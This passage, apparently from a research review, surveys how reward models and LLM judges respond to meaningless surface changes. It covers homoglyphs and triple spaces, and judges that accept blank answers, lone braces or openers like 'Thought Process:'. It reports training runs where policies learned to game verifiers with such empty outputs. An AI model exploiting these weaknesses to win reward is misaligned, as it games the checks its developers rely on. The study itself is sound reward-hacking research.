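Wu and colleagues, at Meta and MIT, tested more models and many more kinds of change. They started with RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Each question in RewardBench comes with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it ranks the better answer first, so guessing gives 50%. They altered these examples in 28 ways that should leave the right ranking unchanged, then measured accuracy again.

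Some alterations follow a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or a space before and after every punctuation mark. Others imitate natural noise, such as typing errors, speech recognition errors or the homoglyphs that software can introduce when it reads scanned pages. A third group targets code, mathematics or safety questions.

The ten models were among the highest-scoring on RewardBench in December 2024. Seven return a score for each answer. The other three are language models that read both answers and choose one, which makes them closer to judge models. The table gives accuracy for eight of the ten models before and after three of the changes. The starting accuracies within a row differ slightly because the changes apply to different subsets of the benchmark.

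| Model | Spaces around punctuation | Keyboard typos | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% → 88% | 90% → 82% | 90% → 51% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 92% → 91% | 91% → 87% | 90% → 59% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 88% → 86% | 85% → 84% | 84% → 60% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 71% → 69% | 75% → 81% | 75% → 55% |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 89% → 89% | 88% → 82% | 88% → 53% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 85% → 82% | 83% → 66% | 83% → 63% |
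| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (chooses between answers) | 93% → 92% | 92% → 90% | 92% → 59% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B (chooses between answers) | 89% → 88% | 91% → 85% | 91% → 59% |

Spaces around punctuation lowered the accuracy of each of the ten models by about 1 or 2 percentage points. Homoglyphs lowered the accuracy of the eight models in the table by 20 to 39 points, to between 51% and 63%, so several did little better than guessing on text that looks normal to a reader.

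Visible typos did much less damage than homoglyphs in most of these models. The comparison isn't exact, because the typo test changed one character in 30% of words and the homoglyph test may have replaced many more. Misleading code comments did more damage than homoglyphs in the same benchmark. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to each line of the better program and "# good" to each line of the worse one, accuracy fell by 35 to 86 points.

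One test used Python programs shortened by deleting unnecessary whitespace, renaming variables and making other edits. The effect ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 18. Because the test combined these edits, it can't show how much of the loss came from removing whitespace.

Accuracy on the original benchmark predicted robustness poorly. Of the seven models that score answers separately, the one most accurate on the unaltered text was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

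### Changing one answer or both

Wu and colleagues put spaces around the punctuation in both answers, and in the question too. Wang and colleagues put triple spaces in only one answer. This matters because a ranking depends on the difference between two scores:

new difference = old difference + (shift in the better answer's score − shift in the worse answer's score).

An equal shift in both scores cancels out, like a constant in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the better answer scores 5.0, the worse one scores 4.0, and extra spacing adds 1.2 to either:

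- Both answers altered: 6.2 against 5.2, so the better answer still wins.
- Only the worse answer altered: 5.0 against 5.2, so the worse answer wins.

A benchmark that alters both answers would show no loss of accuracy in this example, even though the reward model gives a sizable bonus for spacing. The small losses in *reWordBench* are therefore compatible with the large reward gaps in the Skywork model. The studies also differ in their edits and models. Adding spaces around punctuation affects far fewer places in a text than putting triple spaces between all words, and the ten models don't include the one that Wang and colleagues tested.

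The one-sided test is the relevant one for reward hacking, because extra spaces can give one of the policy's answers an advantage over the others. The two-sided test is more useful when the surrounding software changes every answer in the same way and the reward model still has to rank them correctly.

The equation also implies that an equal shift in both scores can't lower accuracy, so in the models that score answers separately, homoglyphs must have moved the two scores by different amounts, often by enough to reverse their order. Part of this effect may come from homoglyphs in the question. If they make the question hard for a model to process, the model has less information for judging which answer fits.

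But accuracy can fall whether homoglyphs raise or lower scores on average. If they mostly lower scores, training would steer a policy away from writing Cyrillic letters. Testing this would require putting homoglyphs in one answer and leaving the question and the other answer unchanged, which neither study did.

Wu and colleagues also examined the scores themselves, as well as the rankings. Some changes that had little effect on accuracy "still drastically change the predicted rewards", which they warn could make reinforcement learning unstable. For this reason, they regard the accuracy losses as a lower bound on the problem. Their remark is about the 28 changes as a group, so it doesn't show how much spaces around punctuation moved the scores.

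To compare models with different scales, the team converted scores outside the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function. This conversion can make a large shift look negligible when a model's scores are already high. A raw score that rises from 0 to 1.2 goes from 0.50 to 0.77 after conversion, while one that rises from 5.0 to 6.2 goes only from 0.993 to 0.998. Yet both shifts count the same in the Bradley-Terry formula, and also in training if the trainer uses the raw scores.

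### Spaces in the question and markers in the template

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of spacing in the question alone on 26 reward models, including some language models that choose between answers. For each pair of answers, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the model's confidence in the better answer, then measured how much it fell when the question changed. Their effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses. To test for significance, they randomly flipped the signs of the losses many times and checked how often this produced a result as strong as the real one.

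On general chat questions, extra spaces around punctuation significantly reduced confidence for three of the 26 models, with effect sizes between 0.21 and 0.25. Random typing errors in the question did so for 11. The Skywork model with the triple-space bias was one of those 11 (0.27), but its loss of confidence from extra spaces (0.14) wasn't significant.

This is consistent with the results for triple spaces. Zang and colleagues did not change the answers, so a model that rewards spacing in answers could still pass their test.

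The software around a reward model can change its input too, for example by omitting a marker from the chat template. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested seven reward models with the template's start marker, end marker or both removed. They measured how far a score falls when an answer is paired with the wrong question, in standard deviations of the model's normal scores. A large fall is good, because it shows that the score depends on whether the answer belongs to the question.

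Removing the start marker changed this fall by about 0.1 at most. Removing the end marker weakened six of the seven models, most of them severely, and left DPA-Mistral-7B unchanged. The fall shrank from 3.16 to 0.51 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and from 2.77 to 0.10 for the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The words of the question and the answer were the same throughout. A mistake in the training software could therefore leave a reward model almost unable to detect an answer to the wrong question, and nobody reading the answers would notice the problem.

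The start marker result is the closest available evidence on duplicated start tokens, which can occur when the template and the tokenizer each add one. But that result comes from removing the marker, and a model that tolerates removal may not tolerate duplication.

There appears to be no published test of how preference reward models score answers with zero-width characters, trailing spaces, extra line breaks or a duplicated start token. The results for text classifiers can't substitute for such a test, because the effect of invisible characters varied so much between classifiers. Anyone who can run an open reward model could easily do the test with a short program that inserts the characters into one copy of an answer and compares the two scores. The program should report results for each topic separately, since an average over all topics would have hidden the effect of triple spaces.

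## Why the score moves when the meaning does not

Triple spaces change the Skywork model's score even when the words stay the same, but the paired answers don't show why. Wang and colleagues leave finding the cause to future research on the model's internals. Their own early attempts to find internal features that wrongly raise the reward had little success.

Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. The preference data may contain too few pairs that differ in spacing for training to correct the reward model's sensitivity to it. Spacing may correlate with something people preferred. The reward model may inherit its sensitivity from the language model it was initialized from. Many reward models compute the score at the last token, which could make changes near the end of an answer matter more.

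### Pairs that never differ in spacing

Suppose that a reward model's score has only two parts:

r = w · content + v · spacing.

Here content measures how good the answer is, and spacing is 1 for a triple-spaced answer and 0 for a normal one. Training adjusts the weights w and v. If answer A beat answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between their scores:

r_A − r_B = w · (content_A − content_B) + v · (spacing_A − spacing_B).

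Training lowers the loss −ln sigmoid(r_A − r_B). The gradient of this loss with respect to v is

−(1 − p) · (spacing_A − spacing_B),

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to A winning. If both answers have normal spacing, the gradient is zero and v stays where it was. The same happens if both have triple spaces, so triple-spaced answers teach the model nothing about spacing unless their rivals have different spacing. If v starts at 0.4, it will still be 0.4 after a million matched pairs.

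The evidence that such pairs are rare is indirect. The language models that Wang and colleagues sampled wrote essentially no triple-spaced answers. Preference datasets contain many answers written by language models, so triple spaces are probably rare there too. But nobody seems to have published a count for the Skywork model's training data.

In the linear model, v gets its gradient only from pairs that differ in spacing, so even ten such pairs among 80,000 would determine it if training ran long enough. Real training usually passes over the data only a few times, so it would move v only part of the way to that value.

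A real network has no separate weight for spacing. Extra whitespace tokens affect the same internal features that the network uses for content. If triple spacing raises a content feature by k, the total response to spacing is v + w · k, which changes whenever training changes w. For example, if runs of spaces slightly activate a feature for program code, a reward model that learns to penalize code in emails would also penalize triple-spaced emails, even without having trained on any. This hypothetical example shows how the response could differ between topics, as it does in the Skywork model. The lack of training pairs can explain why an odd response survives, but not whether it raises or lowers the score.

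### Spacing that goes along with something people preferred

Now suppose that the data do contain 1,000 pairs in which one answer has extra spaces and the two answers are otherwise equally good. The answer with extra spaces won 600 times. The content terms cancel, so the best fit is the v for which sigmoid(v) = 0.6:

v = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

This equals the average reward gap for triple spaces in one round of Wang and colleagues' search. The match is a coincidence, since the example uses invented numbers, and it does not show where Skywork's bias came from. The spaced answer would have to win about three quarters of such pairs to produce the larger gaps on the final test questions.

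A reward model can learn to favor extra spaces even if the people choosing between the answers didn't like them. Suppose one language model writes slightly better answers and also puts extra spaces in all of them. Its answers win 60% of the time, and because the quality and the spaces always occur together, the data can't separate their effects. If a linear reward model has a 0-or-1 feature for each, both weights get the same gradient at every step. Starting from zero, each ends up at about 0.20, so spacing gets half the credit for the better writing.

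Reward models seem to learn from accidental cues like this. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model on each of 25 overlapping subsets of a preference dataset, and did the same for a second dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets, so they could compare the model's accuracy on a pair with and without training on it. In PRISM, the dataset with answers from 21 language models, the identity of the model that wrote an answer was the strongest predictor of these results.

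The reward model never received the names of those models, so it must have picked up their styles. It favored the models whose answers people usually preferred. When people chose an answer from a less popular model, the reward model's accuracy fell moderately on pairs it had trained on and substantially on unseen ones. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models relied too heavily on length for unseen pairs. Their 84 annotated features include length, politeness and emotion, but apparently not spacing. The team inferred each feature's importance from a statistical model rather than by editing the answers and rescoring them.

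A reward model can learn a significant format bias from biased examples that make up less than 1% of its training data.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for such cues in the data itself. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false. The software then keeps the patterns that correlate with a label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. It measures the correlation with an odds ratio, the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

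Ravuru and Srivastava searched the six subsets of RewardBench 2 for patterns that distinguish chosen from rejected answers. In the subset that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten top patterns concerned features such as length and formatting rather than particular words, and they mostly marked the rejected answers. Apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 in the safety subset. Length had an odds ratio of 2.0 even in the subset of questions with several equally good answers. For precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. None of the patterns they describe concerns the spaces between words.

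This search didn't test any reward models, and RewardBench 2 is a benchmark rather than the data that produced Skywork's bias. A strong correlation in the data also doesn't mean that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava showed this with two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. They edited patterns out of the sentences and measured how the predictions changed. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10, but removing it had no reliable effect on either classifier. Of the ten patterns they tested, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data.

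Length is the most plausible link between spacing and human preferences. Triple spacing can nearly double the number of tokens in an answer. A reward model that has learned to favor long answers and estimates length from tokens could give a triple-spaced answer a higher score, even if its training data contained no triple spaces. The results by topic give this idea mixed support. The Skywork model penalized triple spaces in short explanations of scientific concepts, where extra length should be unwelcome, but rewarded them in short creative writing.

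The effect of lists on the same model's scores also depends on the topic. Turning an answer into a list changed its score by 0.02 on average across a broad mix of questions, but by 2.30 for how-to questions. People may well prefer lists in how-to guides, so the model could have learned this from its data. It is much harder to see why people would prefer triple spaces in answers about conspiracy theories.

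### Associations from the base language model

Reward models trained on the same preferences can score answers differently because they started from different language models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That came to about 128,000 answers for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2, including code fragments, emoji and various forms of whitespace.

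Two reward models from the same developer ranked answers quite differently. The Gemma-based model's top answers included "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the Llama-based model put "freedom" first. The lists also contain many words twice, once with a leading space and once without, and the space made almost no difference to the score. The Gemma-based model scored the two versions of "love" 4.344 and 4.312, and the Llama-based model gave both versions of "Freedom" 3.266. But some chat templates strip leading spaces, which would have made the two inputs identical. A space before a single word is also a much smaller change than triple spaces throughout an answer.

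Christian and colleagues also found that more common English words tended to score higher. For the question about the "worst thing ever", this held for eight of the ten models even after the researchers accounted for how positive or negative the words were. They suggest that word frequency in the base model's training text carries over into the reward. If the same effect applied to spacing, it would probably lower the score of triple-spaced prose, which is rare. The Skywork model often raised it instead, so word frequency alone explains that result poorly.

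Finished reward models differ in more than their base model, so comparing them can't isolate the base model's influence. For *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining*, the same group therefore trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical preference pairs with identical settings. They then compared how the Llama and Gemma models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "friends".

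The Llama-based model ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based model did, and relationship words lower. During training on about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, this gap narrowed at first but leveled off about a third of the way through. On another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. For Qwen-based reward models, 100,000 pairs did not close the gap with either the Llama-based or the Gemma-based models.

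The team found the same pattern in the word probabilities of the original language models, before any reward training. They changed the base model and kept the preference data fixed, so their results are causal evidence that a reward model can inherit preferences from its base model. The experiment tested preferences about values, though, and nobody seems to have repeated it with spacing.

A response to spacing that a reward model inherits from its base model might be even harder to remove than an inherited response to values. Preference pairs often differ in what they say about achievement or relationships, but they probably rarely differ in the number of spaces, so training on them would do little to correct the response to spacing.

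Changing the base model usually changes the tokenizer too, so a clear difference between Llama and Qwen reward models could come from the tokenizer or from other differences between the base models. The TokSuite language models differ mainly in their tokenizers, so training a reward model from each one on the same preference pairs would show how much the tokenizer contributes.

### Reading the score at the last token

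Reward models are usually built from language models in which each token's internal vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can therefore reflect the whole answer, and developers usually compute the score from it. This could make the end of an answer especially important to the score.

Nikulkov (2026) tested what a reward model's output means at positions other than the last token in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. He trained ordinary reward models on public Skywork preference data and compared two answers using the model's outputs at the last token, then halfway through. He also trained models with an added penalty that pulls the intermediate outputs toward the final score. The last column shows the typical change in an ordinary model's output from one token to the next, which is the square root of the average squared change he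 reports.

| Base model | Accuracy at last token | Accuracy halfway | Halfway, with the penalty | Typical change per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 63.5% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% | 1.0 |

Halfway through an answer, the ordinary Llama model did little better than guessing, while the model with the penalty reached 84.7%. The first half of an answer therefore contains useful information, but the ordinary model's output isn't meaningful there because training only used the output at the last token.

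*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) found that reward models' outputs before the end token were almost always negative. As in the linear example, training has no influence on these outputs and leaves them at arbitrary values, which needn't be close to zero.

Reading the score one token too early or too late could therefore change it more than triple spaces do. The implementation in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reads the score at the token just before the first padding token, a filler that makes all the sequences in a batch equally long. If a template adds a line break after the end marker, the implementation reads the score at the line break instead. That is harmless if the reward model was trained with the same line break, but may not be otherwise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results for missing end markers support this concern.

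The last token's vector can draw on everything before it, so none of this shows that the words or spaces near the end of an answer count for more than the earlier ones. Zang (2025) tested this in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* by hiding more and more of the text from the front. The reward model's accuracy stayed stable until about 80% was hidden, then dropped sharply. Zang concludes that reward models attend too much to later tokens. But the hidden part began with the question, which is the same for both answers, so hiding it might reduce accuracy only slightly even in a model that weighs every part of the answer equally.

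A better test would add the same material in different places. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did this for a reward based on a rubric (a list of grading criteria) instead of a last-token score. In medicine, the material changed the reward by 41.4 points when appended to the answer and 40.3 when placed inside it. In science, the figures were 19.5 and 18.4. An earlier comparison had shown large differences between subject areas, but its appended material was much longer, and the differences disappeared once the lengths were similar. A test of spacing in a last-token reward model should likewise insert the same number of spaces near the beginning, middle and end.

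Some reward models don't use a separate score at the last token. An implicit reward model compares the probability that a trained language model gives an answer with the probability from a reference model:

reward = β · ln(trained probability / reference probability).

An implicit reward model computes its reward from the answer's log probability, which is a sum with one term per token, so every extra whitespace token adds a term. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) found that these models rely more on superficial token-level cues than models with a separate score, and often generalize worse when the tokens change. They may therefore be more sensitive to spacing, but the Skywork model is not an implicit reward model, so this finding can't explain its bias.

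### Experiments that would separate the explanations

None of the four explanations is supported by causal evidence about spacing. Wang and colleagues' edits show that triple spaces change the score, but not what in the model's training produced that response. The closest causal evidence concerns the base model's influence on values and the effect of removing end markers.

One experiment could test most of the explanations together. Researchers would copy a public preference dataset and give every answer in the copy normal spacing. They would train reward models on both versions from several base models, repeating each run with different random starting weights in the scoring layer. They would then add triple spaces to one answer at a time and record the reward gap by topic.

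| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| No training signal | The gap remains after the spacing is normalized, and may vary with the random starting weights. |
| Correlation with spacing in the data | The gap shrinks or disappears after the spacing is normalized. |
| Preference for length | The gap remains, and other meaningless tokens have a similar effect. |
| Inheritance from the base model | The gap is similar across random starts but differs between base models. |
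| Position of the last token | The gap depends on whether the spaces are near the end. |

An easier first step, which needs no training, is to run the triple-space test on the three Skywork-V2 reward models in *One Bias After Another*, one based on Llama 3.1 and two on Qwen3. If triple spaces raised and lowered the score in the same topics for all three, the shared preference data would become the more likely source. If the pattern changed with the base model, the next question would be whether the tokenizer or the rest of the pretraining was responsible.

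## Judge models that accept blank answers, and policies that learned to give them

Triple spaces raise the Skywork model's score by about a point in some topics, but the policy still has to write an answer to earn the extra reward. Some judge models give the full reward for a blank answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges that compare an answer with a reference solution, and many of them accepted a single blank space as correct.

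### Training with a reference answer and a yes-or-no judge

The judges in these tests are model-based verifiers. Each one receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and outputs YES if the response's final answer matches the reference or NO if it doesn't. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO.

Zhao and colleagues prompted general-purpose judges to compare only the final answers, reply with one word, and output NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A judge that follows these instructions should always reject a blank answer.

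The false positive rate is the share of wrong or empty answers that a judge accepts. A policy that gives an empty answer to every question earns an average reward equal to this rate. Suppose the policy solves half of its questions and the judge accepts every correct solution, so honest attempts earn 0.5 on average. If the judge accepts 70% of blank answers, they earn 0.7 on average, and training will favor them if the policy ever produces one.

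### The training run that exposed the flaw

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its output probabilities moved far from those of the starting model. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 didn't prevent this.

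They then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

The policy had learned to produce stock openers, the phrases that come before a solution. Zhao and colleagues also name "Solution" as one of them. Their list of the policy's responses includes no blank spaces or lone punctuation marks. The researchers tried those afterwards to see how little a judge would accept.

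### Ten nearly empty answers

The follow-up tests used ten fixed answers: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, the three English openers above, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five benchmarks. Three cover math: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (competition problems). The other two, a multi-subject set and NaturalReasoning, cover general knowledge and reasoning. None of the ten answers contains a solution, so every YES is a false positive.

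The table gives the false positive rate for the blank space alone. The last three judges are models trained specifically to check answers.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 82.9% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 57.2% | 89.0% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 17.1% | 14.4% | 23.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 25.5% | 35.9% | 29.0% | 3.9% |
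| OpenAI o1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 17.2% | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 3.9% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 56.2% |
| General-Verifier | 26.7% | 28.6% | 53.4% | 66.8% | 50.5% |
| Omni-Judge | 49.9% | 37.6% | 24.9% | 49.4% | 13.9% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.2% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

A judge that rejects blank answers on one benchmark can accept them on another. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected every blank answer in the 6,000-question multi-subject set but accepted more than half of those on MATH.

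Some judges accepted blank answers far more often than punctuation. On MATH, General-Verifier accepted the blank 66.8% of the time, but a period only 1.3% and a comma 1.6%. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted 35.9% of blanks and 0.3% of commas. LLaMA3-70B accepted blanks, periods and commas at similar rates.

The wording of an opener also mattered. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Solution" 40.1% of the time and "Solution:" 36.6%, but "The solution" only 7.6%.

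Standard accuracy tests don't reveal the problem. Zhao and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with their own on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 but accepted 66.8% of the nearly empty answers on average, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.80 and accepted only 12.6%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, where the model was almost useless as a judge. It rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

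### Where the missing answer comes from

A judge that compares a blank answer with the reference "0.3" should find no match. Judges that accept the blank may be filling in the missing answer themselves and then comparing that with the reference.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of verifiers for mathematics, gives the clearest example. The problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30. The reference answer was 0.3, and the policy's whole answer was an opening brace, "{". In its written reasoning, the verifier described the answer as "{0.3}", a set containing only the number 0.3, concluded that this set is equivalent to the number, and accepted the answer. The 0.3 can only have come from the reference or from the verifier's own arithmetic.

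These two sources lead to different predictions. For a blank answer,

chance of acceptance = chance that the judge fills in an answer × chance that this answer matches the reference.

If the judge copies the reference, the second factor is 1 however hard the question is. If the judge instead solves the question itself, the second factor is its accuracy, so it should accept fewer blanks on harder questions.

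Zhao and colleagues favor the explanation that large models accept blank answers because they solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the response. They noticed Claude 4 sometimes doing this. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate for blank responses then fell from 89.0% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 70.0% to 0.9% on MATH.

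Another of their experiments supports the same explanation, although they present it as a failed defense. They asked judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and took a majority vote over five attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the false positive rate for a blank answer from 14.4% to 91.3% on GSM8K, but only from 3.1% to 4.4% on AIME. Reasoning lets a judge try to solve the question itself, and this model can solve most GSM8K problems but few from AIME. Huang and colleagues measured its base version's accuracy at 88.2% on GSM8K and 0.3% on the 2024 AIME.

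Self-solving can't explain all of these acceptances. LLaMA3-70B accepted more blanks as the mathematics got harder, up to 95.1% on AIME, and it could not have solved that many AIME problems. It may have relied on the reference, or tended to say YES when a response contained nothing to object to. Qwen2.5-72B accepted few blanks on AIME but 90.9% of the answers that read "Solution". On NaturalReasoning, removing the question hardly reduced Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of blanks, which was still 51.3%.

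Most judges seem much harder to fool when the response contains a wrong answer than when it contains no answer. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, built an automated search that uses a model's own predictions to find short, natural-looking strings that change a judge's verdict from NO to YES. When the strings replaced the whole response, at least one worked on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. When they appended the strings to a wrong solution instead, the average success rate was 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 23% for Qwen3-30B and 58.1% for Omni-Judge, which is based on Llama. They used fewer strings for some judges in the second test, which may account for part of the drop.

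Accepting a blank answer is a different failure from preferring extra spaces. When Wang and colleagues tripled the spaces in an answer, its content stayed the same and the score changed by an amount that depended on the topic. A blank answer has no content, but the judge may supply the content itself, so the reward can jump from 0 to 1. A preference reward model has no reference answer to borrow from. A brace or the word "Solution" can have the same effect as a blank answer, so the whitespace isn't essential. Zhao and colleagues did not compare one space with ten spaces or with an empty string, so their rates don't measure sensitivity to spacing. Merging repeated spaces would remove the Skywork model's bonus for triple spacing, but a judge could still accept a blank answer.

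### A more accurate verifier that a policy exploited

Huang and colleagues asked whether a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicts how well it works in training. They built a hybrid verifier in which a model checks only the answers that a rule-based check rejects. The rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones, which the model is meant to recover. The hybrid doesn't protect against blank answers, because the rules reject them and pass them to the model.

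They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with several versions of this verifier. At each checkpoint, they sampled responses to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade them. If the training reward rises above GPT-4o's grades, the policy is probably exploiting the verifier.

In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the model accepts. Both were measured on difficult cases that the rules had rejected. The AIME column gives the trained policy's accuracy on the 2024 competition. The first three rows use the best checkpoint, and the xVerify row uses the final one.

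| Model behind the rules | Precision | Recall | Policy's AIME accuracy | Training reward compared with GPT-4o's grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.3% | Close throughout |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 20.4% | Close throughout |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 0.73 | 0.62 | 17.8% | Far above from about step 450 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 21.7% | Within 0.004 |

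Fine-tuning improved the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on both measures of accuracy but made it worse as a reward. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned on its own to answer with single symbols such as "{" or with long strings of random characters.

The gibberish seems to work differently from the brace. In the example Huang and colleagues print, the verifier copied the random string into its reasoning, stopped reasoning there, and declared the answers equivalent without connecting the string to the reference.

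The fine-tuned verifier failed on other training data too. On a second mathematics dataset, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades at step 400, and the policy's best average accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% with the rules alone. On general science questions, the gap appeared after about 200 steps and grew to roughly 0.2. That policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, below the 36.4% it had scored before any training.

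GPT-4o is an imperfect standard here because it accepted many blank answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests. If it also accepted some of the policy's empty answers in these runs, the true gap was larger than the measured one.

Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer on 471 questions. The table shows the share of answers each verifier accepted for three of these kinds. The Unicode column covers text in full-width, mathematical bold or small-capital characters.

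| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Unicode look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 29.5% | 10.6% | 24.4% |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
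| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The Unicode figures come closest to a homoglyph test for verifiers, but all the answers in that test were wrong, so the figures don't show whether a look-alike letter would make a verifier reject a correct answer.

These rates also didn't predict what happened in training. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted nearly as many empty symbols as its fine-tuned version, and twice as much gibberish, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to find its weaknesses. That is hard to reconcile with the other run, in which the same policy model found the fine-tuned version's weaknesses. The difference could also be due to chance, since there was apparently only one run per verifier on each dataset.

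Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of empty symbols in Huang and colleagues' attacks, but between 46% and 88% of periods and commas on Zhao and colleagues' three mathematics benchmarks. The prompts may explain the difference. In their accuracy tests, Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt for general-purpose models and told those models to reject nonsensical answers. If they used the same prompt for the attacks, the low acceptance rate is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that removing the question protects this judge.

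### Why some verifiers resisted

The two xVerify models are discriminative, which in this study means they output a verdict directly. The others are generative and write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues offer two reasons why the discriminative verifiers were more robust: they write no reasoning that a superficial pattern in the answer could mislead, and training on right-or-wrong labels may teach them to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

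Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the first reason is not a full explanation. Their general-purpose judges also replied with a single word and no reasoning, and LLaMA3-70B still accepted most blanks. The second reason has more support. Multi-sub RM learned from 160,000 labeled examples to output only YES or NO, and it accepted the ten nearly empty answers 1.1% of the time on average.

Training a model for verification wasn't enough on its own either. General-Verifier and Omni-Judge both had such training but accepted 9.7% and 14.3% on average, and both write more than a verdict. General-Verifier's prompt includes instructions to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, followed by an instruction not to solve the question. Omni-Judge has to begin its report by writing down the student's final answer. When the response is blank, both formats could easily lead the model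 to supply an answer itself. Training on labeled verdicts and outputting only a verdict looks like the safest combination, although this comparison covers only a handful of models that differ in many other ways.

### From gibberish to empty strings

The policy in Zhao and colleagues' run ended up producing openers, and the policies in Huang and colleagues' runs ended up producing symbols and gibberish. Li and colleagues recorded policies that ended up producing nothing.

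The researchers trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 500 MATH problems, with the unmodified Qwen3-30B as the judge. They did ten runs with different random seeds, each producing 8,000 responses over 500 steps. The policy received none of the strings from their automated search, so it had to find any weakness in the judge by itself.

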